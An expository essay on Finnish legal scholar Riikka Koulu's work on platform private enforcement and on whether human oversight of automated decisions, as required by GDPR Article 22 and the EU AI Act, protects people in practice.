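# Riikka Koulu on human oversight of algorithms and AI law in the EU

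## Koulu's career, her book on private enforcement, and the EU rules she writes about

Riikka Koulu is a Finnish legal scholar who studies how the use of software in decision-making affects law. She directs the Legal Tech Lab at the University of Helsinki, where she has been associate professor of social and legal implications of AI in the faculties of law and social sciences since February 2023. Her main subject in AI policy is human oversight, which means any arrangement in which a person supervises, reviews or can stop an automated system. EU law and guidance on AI rely heavily on human oversight, and in two 2020 articles Koulu argued that they rely on overseers for more than research on people and machines supports.

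Koulu came to this subject from procedural law, which governs how disputes are handled rather than who should win them. In her doctoral work, *Dispute resolution and technology* (Koulu, 2016), she examined online systems that settle disputes and then enforce the result themselves, a practice she called a new grey area of conflict management. Her interests have since moved towards the state. On her University of Helsinki profile, she describes herself as a socio-legal scholar who combines legal analysis with empirical research, mostly from the perspective of public law, and lists human oversight and interface design as her current work. She has also spent time at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, where, according to its profile *Riikka Koulu, Prof. Dr*, she worked on algorithmic fairness and how private platforms manage conflicts.

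The Legal Tech Lab began in November 2016, the month Koulu received her doctorate. Koulu, Kallio and Hakkarainen (2017) described it in *Law and Digitalization*, a report on its aims, as a non-profit, interdisciplinary pilot project and the law faculty's in-house start-up. It would do research, train law students for digital workplaces and take part in public debate, with the overall aim of improving access to justice. They complained that courts and law firms were going digital with very little unbiased information about the consequences, and might repeat their old working methods in digital form. Alongside the academic work, they planned hackathons and commissioned studies for public bodies. The Lab's later projects include several on automation in public administration.

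### Coercion without a court

Three years after her dissertation, Koulu (2019) returned to the same problem in a book, *Law, Technology and Dispute Resolution: Privatisation of Coercion*. Coercion in law means making people comply when they will not do so willingly. Most people who lose a case pay what they owe, but when someone doesn't, the winner needs enforcement to get the money or goods they are due. Modern states claim the sole right to enforce decisions, which political theorists call the state's monopoly on violence.

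Koulu's use of the word "violence" covers debt collection, and one of her invented cases shows what she means by it. Violetta, an artist in Helsinki, buys a used amplifier from a company in Berlin for €1,000, finds a scratch on it and refuses to pay. The seller sues her in Helsinki and wins. She still refuses, so the Finnish enforcement authorities take the money out of her salary. Nobody uses physical force on Violetta, but the authorities take the money despite her refusal. Koulu is following the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who held that there is no law without the possibility of applying it by force.

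Private judging is much older than the internet, and states have long tolerated it. In arbitration, two parties agree to let a private tribunal decide their dispute, but the tribunal cannot seize anyone's property. Under the New York Convention of 1958, the winner has to take the award to a national court, which can refuse to recognise it on certain grounds, for instance that the arbitration agreement was invalid or that the award offends public policy. Private parties may decide disputes, but a court checks whether the procedure was fair before anyone can use coercion. Koulu calls this compromise the "traditional ideal model".

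Some online platforms do not need the court. In another of her cases, a German sound engineer orders cables from an American company through an online marketplace. He receives pink cables instead of the black ones he expected, and the seller refuses to refund him. He complains to the marketplace, which compares his photographs with those in the listing and decides in his favour. It refunds him, then deducts the sum from the seller's account. This works because the same business hosts the sale, judges the dispute and has access to the seller's money.

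The real system behind this story is eBay's. Under the user agreement of November 2017, which Koulu analyses, every seller accepts in advance that eBay makes the final decision on a refund. If the seller loses, eBay may ask the payment company PayPal to remove the funds from the seller's account, may charge another payment method, or may use a collection agency. Buyers and sellers can raise only a few standard complaints: the item never came, it did not match its description, the payment did not arrive, or the sale needs cancelling. This short list helps make automation possible, and automation explains the volume of disputes, usually estimated in the literature at around 60 million a year. Koulu describes PayPal as eBay's subsidiary, but eBay had spun it off in 2015. If anything, this helps her case, because by 2017 the power to take a seller's money rested on contract terms rather than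 common ownership.

eBay's terms present the decision as a contractual allocation of liability between the company and the seller under a "Money Back Guarantee". Koulu gives two reasons why contract alone is not enough to justify the deduction. Taking someone's money against their will is a use of force, however it is labelled, and needs a justification. And where no affordable court exists, accepting the platform's terms is not much of a choice. National consumer and contract law still apply to the platform, and competition gives it some reason to treat its users decently, but neither provides for an independent person to check, after the decision and before the deduction, whether the particular seller had a fair hearing.

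### What could make it legitimate

The book's deeper subject is legitimacy, the quality that makes people or the legal system accept a decision as justified. Courts get some of it from authority and ritual. People stand when the judge comes in, whatever they think of the judge. Arbitration has much less ceremony. Koulu draws on the Canadian legal scholar Fabien Gélinas and his colleagues, who suggest that the parties' active participation makes up for that lack. She connects this with studies by Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, who found that feeling heard is central to whether people think a procedure is fair. An automated refund process has no ceremony, and people can do little to participate beyond choosing a standard complaint.

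She then tests three justifications that lawyers have used for coercion in disputes. Each relies on something outside the law for its force, an idea she takes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described law, politics and the economy as separate systems in which certain shared concepts have different meanings.

The political justification is sovereignty, because a court may use force on the authority of a democratic state. Koulu argues that states have not delegated this power by encouraging online dispute resolution, since real delegation would keep the court's check before enforcement, which the platforms have dropped. She does not expect a treaty to fix this. The UN's commission on trade law tried to draft common rules for online disputes but stopped in 2016, having produced only non-binding technical notes.

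The economic justification for private enforcement is consent, which must be voluntary to count. This justification looks more promising for a platform, since every user has clicked "agree", but Koulu thinks such consent is largely fictional where users cannot negotiate the terms and have nowhere else to take a small cross-border claim. Her point seems stronger for an individual selling an old synthesiser than for a large trader whose prices already cover refunds.

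The remaining candidate is access to justice, the idea that a fair procedure justifies its outcome. This could in principle cover both private and public systems, because it does not depend on who decides. The European Court of Human Rights has held, in *Hornsby v Greece*, that carrying out a judgment is an integral part of the trial. But human rights duties fall mainly on states, and courts decide case by case what fairness requires, so a platform's designers would have no general standard to follow.

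Koulu also considers a newer answer, "code is law", a phrase she credits to the American law professor Lawrence Lessig. Some enthusiasts for blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party controls) take it to mean that software can replace courts altogether. A smart contract, a program that releases payment automatically once its conditions are met, gives nobody a chance to cheat and so, supposedly, leaves nothing to dispute. In June 2016 someone exploited a mistake in the code of an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain and drained a large part of its money. If code was law, this was legal, but the network's developers rejected that view and reversed the transactions in July. Koulu takes the episode to show that even self-executing systems need what she calls "the safety valve of human intervention". She also objects, more philosophically, that a rule nobody can break is a form of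 control rather than law.

None of the four justifications works, which leaves what Koulu calls a justificatory crisis. She wants lawmakers to recognise private enforcement as coercion and regulate it as such, rather than ban it. A ban would be nearly impossible to enforce, and the platforms meet a need that courts have failed to meet. She allows that cheaper, digital public courts might one day reduce the problem. Koulu works from invented cases, contract terms and legal theory, not from data on how well platforms decide. She gives good reasons to think that the usual justifications do not fit, but she does not show whether the owner of the pink cables got a worse decision than a court would have given him, and in practice a court would probably never have decided his case.

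### The rules on automated decisions

eBay's system is one form of algorithmic decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make a decision or to prepare one for a human. The book also has an example of the preparatory kind. Courts in the American state of Wisconsin used a program called Compas at sentencing to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. A defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that this violated due process, and in 2016 the state's Supreme Court held that judges could take the program's assessment into account. Koulu warns that such tools can entrench existing biases and make decisions less transparent. Unlike the eBay seller, Loomis did have a human judge. How much protection that gave him depends on what the judge did with the score.

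The EU has tried to secure a place for that human through both hard and soft law. Hard law, such as the New York Convention, is binding, and courts enforce it. Soft law includes guidelines, recommendations, codes of conduct and documents such as the UN commission's technical notes. Nobody has to obey it, but companies and officials often do, and legislators sometimes turn it into binding rules later.

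When Koulu began writing on oversight, the main binding rule was Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied since May 2018. As adopted, the article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health data.

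Someone who falls under the contract or consent exception has at least the rights to obtain human intervention from the organisation, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the automation, the article requires the statute to lay down its own "suitable measures" but does not specify these rights. This difference is important for public authorities, which usually act under statute.

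The exceptions match the justifications in Koulu's book fairly closely. Authorisation by law corresponds to sovereignty, contract and explicit consent to private autonomy, and the safeguards to a small part of access to justice. If clicking "agree" was weak support for eBay's power over its sellers, it is probably no better support for a lender's scoring system. The justification for such a system then depends heavily on the human who intervenes afterwards.

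Article 22 also applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a clerk signs off every output, the decision is formally no longer solely automated, and the organisation might claim that the article does not apply. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this and wrote in guidelines revised in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Those guidelines are themselves soft law.

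Soft law also supplied the vocabulary for kinds of oversight. In April 2019 an expert group that the European Commission had appointed published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with human agency and oversight as the first of seven requirements. The group distinguished three degrees:

- **Human in the loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. A caseworker who has to approve each benefit decision before it goes out is in the loop.
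- **Human on the loop:** a person can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it in operation, without passing each decision. A team that follows error rates and adjusts the software is on the loop.
- **Human in command:** a person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. An agency head who keeps software away from child custody cases is in command.

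The group conceded that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable, and said that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has since made human oversight mandatory for high-risk systems.

All three definitions concern powers to step in, monitor or switch the system off. A caseworker can have all three powers and still approve a wrong decision, because the screen showed no sign of a problem or because two hundred other files were waiting. Koulu starts from this problem and asks what a person can actually achieve once the EU rules have put them in the loop.

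## Koulu's case that EU policy overestimates the human overseer

In *Human Control over Automation*, her main criticism of this human safeguard, Koulu (2020) argued that decades of research had shown how badly people supervise machines, and that the EU had ignored this research in its policy documents on AI. She concluded that the human overseer probably serves a different purpose, making automated decisions acceptable. She published the paper in April 2020, a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. She wanted the debate at once because the Commission was about to turn its policy into law and she expected criticism to be harder afterwards.

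### Why people make poor supervisors

Koulu begins with a 1951 list comparing what people and machines do well. It comes from a report on air navigation edited by Paul Fitts, an American psychologist and former Air Force officer. Fitts credited people with better perception, judgment, improvisation and long-term memory, and machines with greater speed and power and better computation, repetition, short-term memory and multitasking. Researchers nicknamed his eleven statements HABA-MABA, for "humans are better at, machines are better at", and still cite them, often to disagree.

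Koulu objects to the assumption behind the list that one can cleanly separate human actions from machine actions and put the human in charge. She calls this the human/machine dichotomy. In practice, human and machine actions mix. If software moves a case to the top of the pile and writes the summary that the caseworker reads, the caseworker's decision is not purely human.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, which is mostly watching for faults and taking over when the machine fails. People do both badly, because watching is boring and they are out of practice when they have to take over. Automation can therefore make the hard part of a job harder by removing the easy part. Koulu adds the problems of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends,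 and alert fatigue, which sets in when hospital staff hear so many alarms that they stop reacting.

The sociologist Charles Perrow (Koulu's article calls him John) argued in 1984 that some accidents have no single culprit. He called them "normal" because they are bound to happen in a complex system where one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish asked who gets the blame when an automated system fails. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The crew, suddenly flying by hand with confusing readings, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators and the press blamed human error, although the design of the automation had contributed. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human takes the blame for a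 system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact.

Koulu sees this as a warning to lawyers, because a rule that puts a human in charge also provides someone to blame. Later work supports her. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures of human oversight into five groups, only one of which is mainly about the person. The other four cover the machine, the workflow, the interface, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws.

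### From cockpits to case files

Much of this research concerns people who watch a machine continuously and may have seconds to react. Someone who reviews benefit claims has more time, and must decide every case rather than wait for a rare alarm. Perrow's chain reactions are also less likely where a wrong decision can sit in an appeal queue for months, though eBay's automated refunds come closer to what he had in mind. But a caseworker who wrongly approves a refusal may never learn of the mistake, whereas a pilot usually finds out quickly.

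Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, make a similar distinction. The overseer of a self-driving car may need sustained attention, while someone who checks hiring or credit decisions may need training in moral reasoning. They add that for some aims, such as fairness, there is no agreed right answer to test the overseer against.

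Bainbridge's work probably applies to claims handling better than Koulu's other sources do. If software handles the simple claims, staff get only the difficult ones, without the routine work that taught their predecessors what a normal claim looks like.

The evidence on automation bias is less settled than Koulu's account suggests. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's crowd-work platform, who wanted to finish quickly and had no stake in the task. Where experts did realistic work, the bias was much weaker or absent. But in the experiment behind *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), AI recommendations made people more willing to say yes on weaker evidence, and experts shifted as much as novices.

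Judges are a better comparison than pilots. Many American courts give judges risk scores like the one in the Loomis case, for both pretrial release and sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on how judges use these scores and found no sign that they rely on them too much. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges who saw the tool's recommendation followed it 70% of the time, and their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those in the control group. The influence of such tools may also fade. It declined over time in Virginia, and in Kentucky, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), judges first adjusted to their tool and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

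So these judges were not approving the tool's advice without examining it, but they did not always have good reasons for disagreeing. When Virginia's judges departed from the tool's advice, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. In a study of 62 judges elsewhere, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they noticed aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted very little. The research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cover is overwhelmingly American, and most of the tools are closer to a points table than to modern AI.

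In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on a task closer to ordinary casework. A creditor can get a default judgment when the debtor never responds to the lawsuit. In Los Angeles, court staff spend about four minutes on each of these cases, checking over a dozen legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant that reads the file, recommends whether to treat each requirement as met, and quotes the passages it relied on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, and gave each student 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case.

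Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it and took about a quarter less time per requirement. They corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students avoided. On six of the seven requirements they scored slightly higher than the assistant alone, but the difference may be due to chance. Both groups caught only half of the few cases with a gap in the record of who had owned the debt.

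Koulu's sources would lead one to expect worse results, but the students worked under favourable conditions. They had a checklist, quotations they could verify, and more than twice the time that court staff get. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that newer ones have long overtaken. Newer models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch because a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to look.

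The Los Angeles researchers also checked how the court had done without AI. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, but the court had rejected none on these requirements. Koulu compares overseers with what EU policy promises of them, but a court also has to compare them with its staff's current performance, which was poor here.

Overseers are supposed to prevent discrimination as well as errors. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment run for the European Commission in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. About a third decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" system that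 ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. They did not follow either very closely, which the researchers describe as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even so, the advice affected their decisions. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those advised by the discriminatory system favoured men. People can apparently distrust a system, overrule it often, and still absorb some of its bias.

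Koulu's abstract says that earlier research has "undeniably" demonstrated the shortcomings of human control. This is fair for people who monitor machines for hours, but the evidence on case review is mixed. Reviewers are often willing to disagree with software, but they are not very good at knowing when they should. This is the usual failure in case review, and it differs somewhat from the one Koulu describes.

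### Working back from the solution

Koulu then argues that EU policy ignores these limits. She examines three documents: the Commission's 2018 strategy *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, the expert group's ethics guidelines of April 2019, and a Commission communication of the same month, which repeated the group's recommendations on oversight almost word for word.

Koulu takes her method from the Australian political scientist Carol Bacchi, who calls it "What's the problem represented to be?" Bacchi argues that every proposed solution implies a view of what the problem is. A government that responds to unemployment with training courses implies that the unemployed lack skills, not that there are too few jobs. The analyst works back from the solution, asking what it takes for granted, what it leaves out, and whether the problem could be described differently. Finally, the analyst has to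 ask the same questions about their own analysis.

Koulu traces EU policy on human oversight back to a picture of AI as an independent force that threatens human autonomy. Much of her evidence is the grammar of the policy documents, which mostly leaves out the people who build, buy and profit from AI systems. In the Commission's definition, AI systems "display intelligent behaviour" by analysing their surroundings and taking actions. The documents describe AI technologies as needing data to improve, but don't mention developers who choose to collect it. The expert group warns that AI systems may manipulate people by harnessing their subconscious processes.

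The remedy depends on where the threat comes from. A human who can stop the technology is an obvious answer if the technology itself is the danger, but asking one of the remaining caseworkers to check the output will not help much if the danger is an agency that bought cheap software and cut half its caseworkers. Koulu notes that the Commission's strategy relies on product liability, data protection, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and leaves out competition law and administrative law. It also presents AI as new, and so ignores the lessons of earlier office computerisation. She finds no discussion of whether overseers can do their job, when they should intervene, or what expertise they need.

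Koulu's argument from omissions is more persuasive than her argument from grammar, because people say that a printer prints without thinking that it has a will. She gives examples rather than a count, and one of her quotations from the guidelines mentions AI systems "and the human beings behind them". The guidelines also list questions for organisations that use AI, covering who the overseer is, how they can intervene, and what prevents over-reliance at work. These questions don't set standards, but whoever wrote them presumably knew about over-reliance.

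Koulu also reads the guidelines as implying that human control is enough to make AI ethical. That reading seems too strong, because the guidelines set six other requirements.

As a footnote in Koulu's article explains, Bacchi's method studies how a policy frames a problem, not how the people involved see it. The three documents leave out the research on supervision, but one would need interviews or earlier drafts to tell whether the drafters had never heard of it, thought it too detailed for an ethics guide, or lost it in a compromise. Koulu offers two explanations for the emphasis on human control, which are false assumptions about what it can do or a purpose other than actual oversight. Another possible explanation is that the drafters knew oversight was imperfect and thought it better than nothing.

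A bigger weakness is that Koulu takes "human oversight" to mean oversight by operators, the people closest to the machine. She admits this when she applies her method to her own work, and also admits that the documents do not share the assumption. The expert group's "human in command" can decide not to use a system at all. Koulu's evidence is a strong reason not to rely on the human in the loop, but it hardly applies to the human in command. Experiments on bored operators don't show whether a city council can turn down a fraud-detection program, since the council has months to decide, can ask for evidence, and has no alarm to watch. The council may still decide badly for other reasons, perhaps because it expects the program to save money.

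### Oversight as a justification for automation

Koulu thinks legitimacy explains why everyone insists on human overseers even though people supervise so badly. The only decision-makers the law recognises are humans and organisations that it treats as persons, and people expect a legal decision to come from someone. A human reviewer lets an authority automate its work and still meet this expectation. Koulu first raises this idea as a question, but later states outright that the EU's documents use human control to justify more automation. Human review is also an easy policy, because Parliament can create a right to it and developers can build a screen for the reviewer without anyone having the "grueling" debate about who holds power over the technology.

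Koulu uses Bainbridge's paper against human control, but Bainbridge was not arguing for removing people. Koulu notes in a footnote that Bainbridge expected substantial human involvement to remain, for example because some tasks are not worth the cost of automating and because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. The second reason is close to Koulu's suspicion that the overseer is there partly to reassure people.

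Two years later Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reached a similar conclusion from a much larger set of documents. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world, 20 of which, like Article 22 of the GDPR, restrict "solely" automated decisions. He judged that most research at the time showed people could not supervise algorithms in the way these policies required. In his view the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and software vendors shift blame to front-line staff. Green also noticed that policymakers who cited evidence on how people work with algorithms usually expressed doubts about oversight, so some of them evidently required it despite knowing the problem.

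Evidence that oversight works badly does not show that it exists to legitimise automation. Koulu gives no example of an authority that adopted a system because a human reviewer made it look safe. The Loomis case in Wisconsin is closer to such an example, since the court accepted the risk score on condition that it would not determine the sentence.

Koulu warns about the future effects of juridification, the turning of a political or ethical idea into a binding legal concept. Once oversight is law, lawyers argue about it in legal terms. Someone who has lost a benefit can argue in court that the reviewer had no authority to change the decision, but they cannot get far by arguing that human review is a poor safeguard in general, because the legislature has already decided that it is a good one.

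Criticism has continued since the AI Act became law in 2024, even inside the EU's institutions. The Commission's own EU Policy Lab concluded in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), an article on the 2023 experiment, that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. In a paper published that September, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, called many common assumptions about oversight overly optimistic (EDPS, 2025). But the paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, and its practical advice is about making oversight work better. This fits a narrower version of Koulu's prediction, in which officials can still criticise how oversight works but seldom ask whether the law should depend on it.

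Koulu does not say what the law should depend on instead. She points out that Bacchi's method is meant for criticism, not policy recommendations. Her conclusion asks only for better interaction design, safeguards beyond human control, and accountability rules that do not expect the impossible of operators. Green is more specific. He would make an agency justify in writing why it wants an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using it. An agency could get that evidence by running a trial like the one in Los Angeles. These requirements would move much of the responsibility from the operator to the people in command.

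Koulu also allows for a more charitable explanation of why policymakers want a human involved. A legal decision must be not only correct but also justified to the person it affects, and a human may matter to that justification even if they never catch a mistake.

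## What a human adds to a legal decision, and whether the AI Act secures it

Eight months later, in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, Koulu (2020) took up this possibility and asked what a person contributes to a legal decision. She found that one contribution is discretion, the freedom the law leaves a decision-maker to weigh the circumstances of a case. The other is what she calls the encounter, the meeting between a person seeking justice and a human decision-maker. People's feeling of being heard depends on this meeting. She argued that human oversight has to be compared with these two contributions to know whether it is meaningful.

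### Discretion and the encounter

Judges and officials need discretion because no statute foresees every case. Someone who may depart from the usual answer can prevent an absurd result, and when a judge does so in a new kind of case, the decision may become a precedent and develop the law. The same freedom also allows arbitrary decisions. Legal systems therefore protect discretion with rules on judges' independence and impartiality, and restrain it with publicity, personal responsibility and penalties for misuse of power. Written reasons also restrain it, because a judge who treats a case as exceptional has to explain specifically what made it exceptional.

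Reasons also help to prove that an encounter took place, because a judgment that answers a party's argument shows that the judge considered it. The parties may care more about having been able to speak their mind, as Lind and Tyler found. Koulu writes less about the encounter than about discretion, since procedural law mainly takes the judge's point of view. She also borrows the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's suggestion that the pauses and silences in court procedure, which look inefficient, may give judges time to think. If so, an agency that automates away every delay may also remove time to think.

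In Koulu's account, automation moves decisions "upstream", from caseworkers to the people who design the system. Before automation, a caseworker looks at an irregular payment and decides whether to count it as income. To automate that step, someone has to decide this in advance for all claimants and write the answer into the software. That person is usually a designer working with a legal expert, and neither meets the claimants.

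The aims of the project matter a great deal. Koulu draws on Kenneth Laudon's 1974 study of computers in American public administration, which found that when a central authority outside the organisation set the goals, projects tended to concentrate on saving money, central control and watching employees. Organisations that set their own goals were more likely to try to improve their work.

Koulu concedes that caseworkers never had unlimited discretion, because decrees, internal guidelines and office habits limited them long before computers did. Courts and agencies also make many routine decisions that need no discretion, and in these, she writes, "the human is already out of the loop". She also accepts that not every case needs an encounter, and that authorities can simulate one to some extent. Discretion and the encounter become decisive in exceptional cases, where the standard routine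 does not fit.

These concessions make Koulu's argument more plausible, and Finnish law now makes a similar distinction between routine and discretionary decisions. But a case that looks routine on screen may turn out to be exceptional once someone reads the attached letter. Koulu mentions that the two kinds are hard to tell apart, but does not pursue the point.

### Easy to install and easy to prove

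Koulu had already described human review as an easy policy. Here she adds that it changes little, because humans already make legal decisions. She also says an agency can easily prove that the review took place, because the system will record that a user pressed the button or ticked the box.

The records look much the same whether the user studied the file or never read it. An agency can therefore comply with the requirement without protecting anyone. Koulu warns that oversight may become "an empty procedural shell", a safeguard that justifies automation but does not defend people's rights. Oversight may even do harm if caseworkers who used to decide claims now only approve them, because it then adds to the loss of discretion that it should prevent.

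In an invented case, Leena applies for housing benefit. The agency's software adds up the payments into her bank account and puts her over the income limit, but €2,400 of the total was her brother repaying a loan. The rules let the agency disregard a one-off payment if counting it would be unreasonable. In February 2020, the European Commission described four forms of human oversight in its White Paper on AI, a policy document that preceded the AI Act, and Leena's chances of getting the benefit differ under each.

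If a person has to validate the output before the decision takes effect, a caseworker sees Leena's refusal before she does. The White Paper used the rejection of a social security application as its example of this kind of oversight. The log would show that a named caseworker opened the file at 10:42 and approved the refusal at 10:43. A caseworker who noticed the loan could give Leena her benefit without her having to ask. If the caseworker missed it, she would still be refused, and the only difference would be a person's name on the letter.

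A human can also review a decision after it is made. The White Paper's example is the automatic refusal of a credit card. If Leena's case were reviewed this way, the log would contain her request, the reviewer's name and the outcome. She could explain the loan, so the reviewer would know what to check. But she would have no money in the meantime, and the review would not help claimants who do not complain.

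A person might instead monitor the system while it runs, with the power to stop it. The log would prove that someone was on duty and that the refusal rate stayed within its usual range. Monitoring would not help Leena if her problem is rare. But if the software started counting every loan repayment as income, an attentive monitor could help thousands of people who would never have appealed.

The remaining form is a limit built into the design. Koulu gives the example of driverless cars that hand control to a person in certain situations. The agency's software might have to send every claim with one unusually large payment to a caseworker, and the log would be proof that the rule was active. Leena would get a decision-maker with discretion, but only if the designers had thought of cases like hers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns against assuming that software will hand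 over unusual cases by itself, because software often cannot detect when it has reached its limits.

None of these logs would show whether anyone had understood the payment.

### What the AI Act requires

Koulu complained that the EU's emerging AI policy gave little guidance on what makes oversight "meaningful". This was slightly too harsh even in 2020, since the data protection guidelines she cites already required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. But the guidelines gave much less detail about what the review itself should involve.

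The AI Act is more detailed. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
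- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system. It must build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the customer to carry out, or both. The customer, which the Act calls the deployer, has separate duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A benefits agency that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, generally keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people like Leena that it uses the system in decisions about them.

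This answers part of Koulu's complaint. A caseworker who is not allowed to depart from the software's recommendation lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. An agency that tells nobody how the software works will have trouble showing that its staff are competent. But neither article limits the number of files per overseer or sets a minimum time for each, and Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. So Leena's caseworker could have every ability on the list but only one minute for her file.

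Article 14 is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities from this requirement on the ground that it is disproportionate. Compliance with this rule is also the easiest to prove with a log.

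Much of this follows from the AI Act regulating AI largely as a product. A manufacturer can guarantee that a machine has a stop button, but not that a caseworker in another organisation will read a letter. Koulu had noticed the same emphasis in the Commission's 2020 documents, in which the Commission treated AI as a product safety issue, focused on checks before use and gave too little attention to remedies afterwards.

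She has since co-written a Finnish handbook, *Tekoälyn sääntely* ("Regulating AI", 2025), with Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo, Ida Koivisto and Suvi Sankari. Raskulla (2025), in *Vapautuuko tekoäly kahleistaan?*, reports that she and her co-authors ask how well such technical product rules can protect fundamental rights and democracy. They criticise the Act for having few duties and penalties that protect fundamental rights, and for leaving terms such as "significant harm" open. They leave these questions to future practice.

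The handbook also explains how AI, as the Act defines it, differs from automated decision-making in general. If Leena's agency uses a simple program that applies fixed rules written by people, Article 14 may not cover it, even though the program could also wrongly refuse her.

For now, Article 14 does not bind any benefits agency. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that should help companies comply were late. The new dates are:

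| Systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including eligibility for public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that are already in use when the rules start to apply | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Older systems come under the rules sooner if their design changes significantly. An agency that installs a benefits system in 2027 and makes no such change could therefore use it for about three years before Article 14 applied.

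### What remains undefined

The EDPS has supplied in non-binding guidance the definition that Koulu found missing. It calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" when it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. It also adopts four conditions from researchers led by Sarah Sterz. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the system's decisions, real freedom to overrule it, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected.

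The AI Act covers the means of intervention and the information fairly well but freedom less well, as one of the EDPS's examples shows. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Article 26 would probably rule out the managers' bans. Whether it would rule out the heavy workloads depends on how courts interpret "necessary support".

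The Act does not mention intentions. From 2016 to 2019, under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government matched tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and sent them debt notices when the figures differed. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and understanding to stop wrong notices, but many processed them without proper review because management wanted a high volume. A provider could meet every requirement of Article 14 and still sell its system to an agency run this way.

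The practical advice in the guidance would help more than another general duty. An agency could let reviewers form their own view before they see the recommendation, train them on cases the software got wrong, or plant false cases to test their attention, as airports do with X-ray images. Auditors could also examine how often staff agree with the system. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone does not show whether the program was good or the officers uncritical. The EDPS admits that standard ways to measure how well overseers perform are still needed. Until these exist, regulators will find it much easier to check whether an overseer was appointed than whether the overseer was effective.

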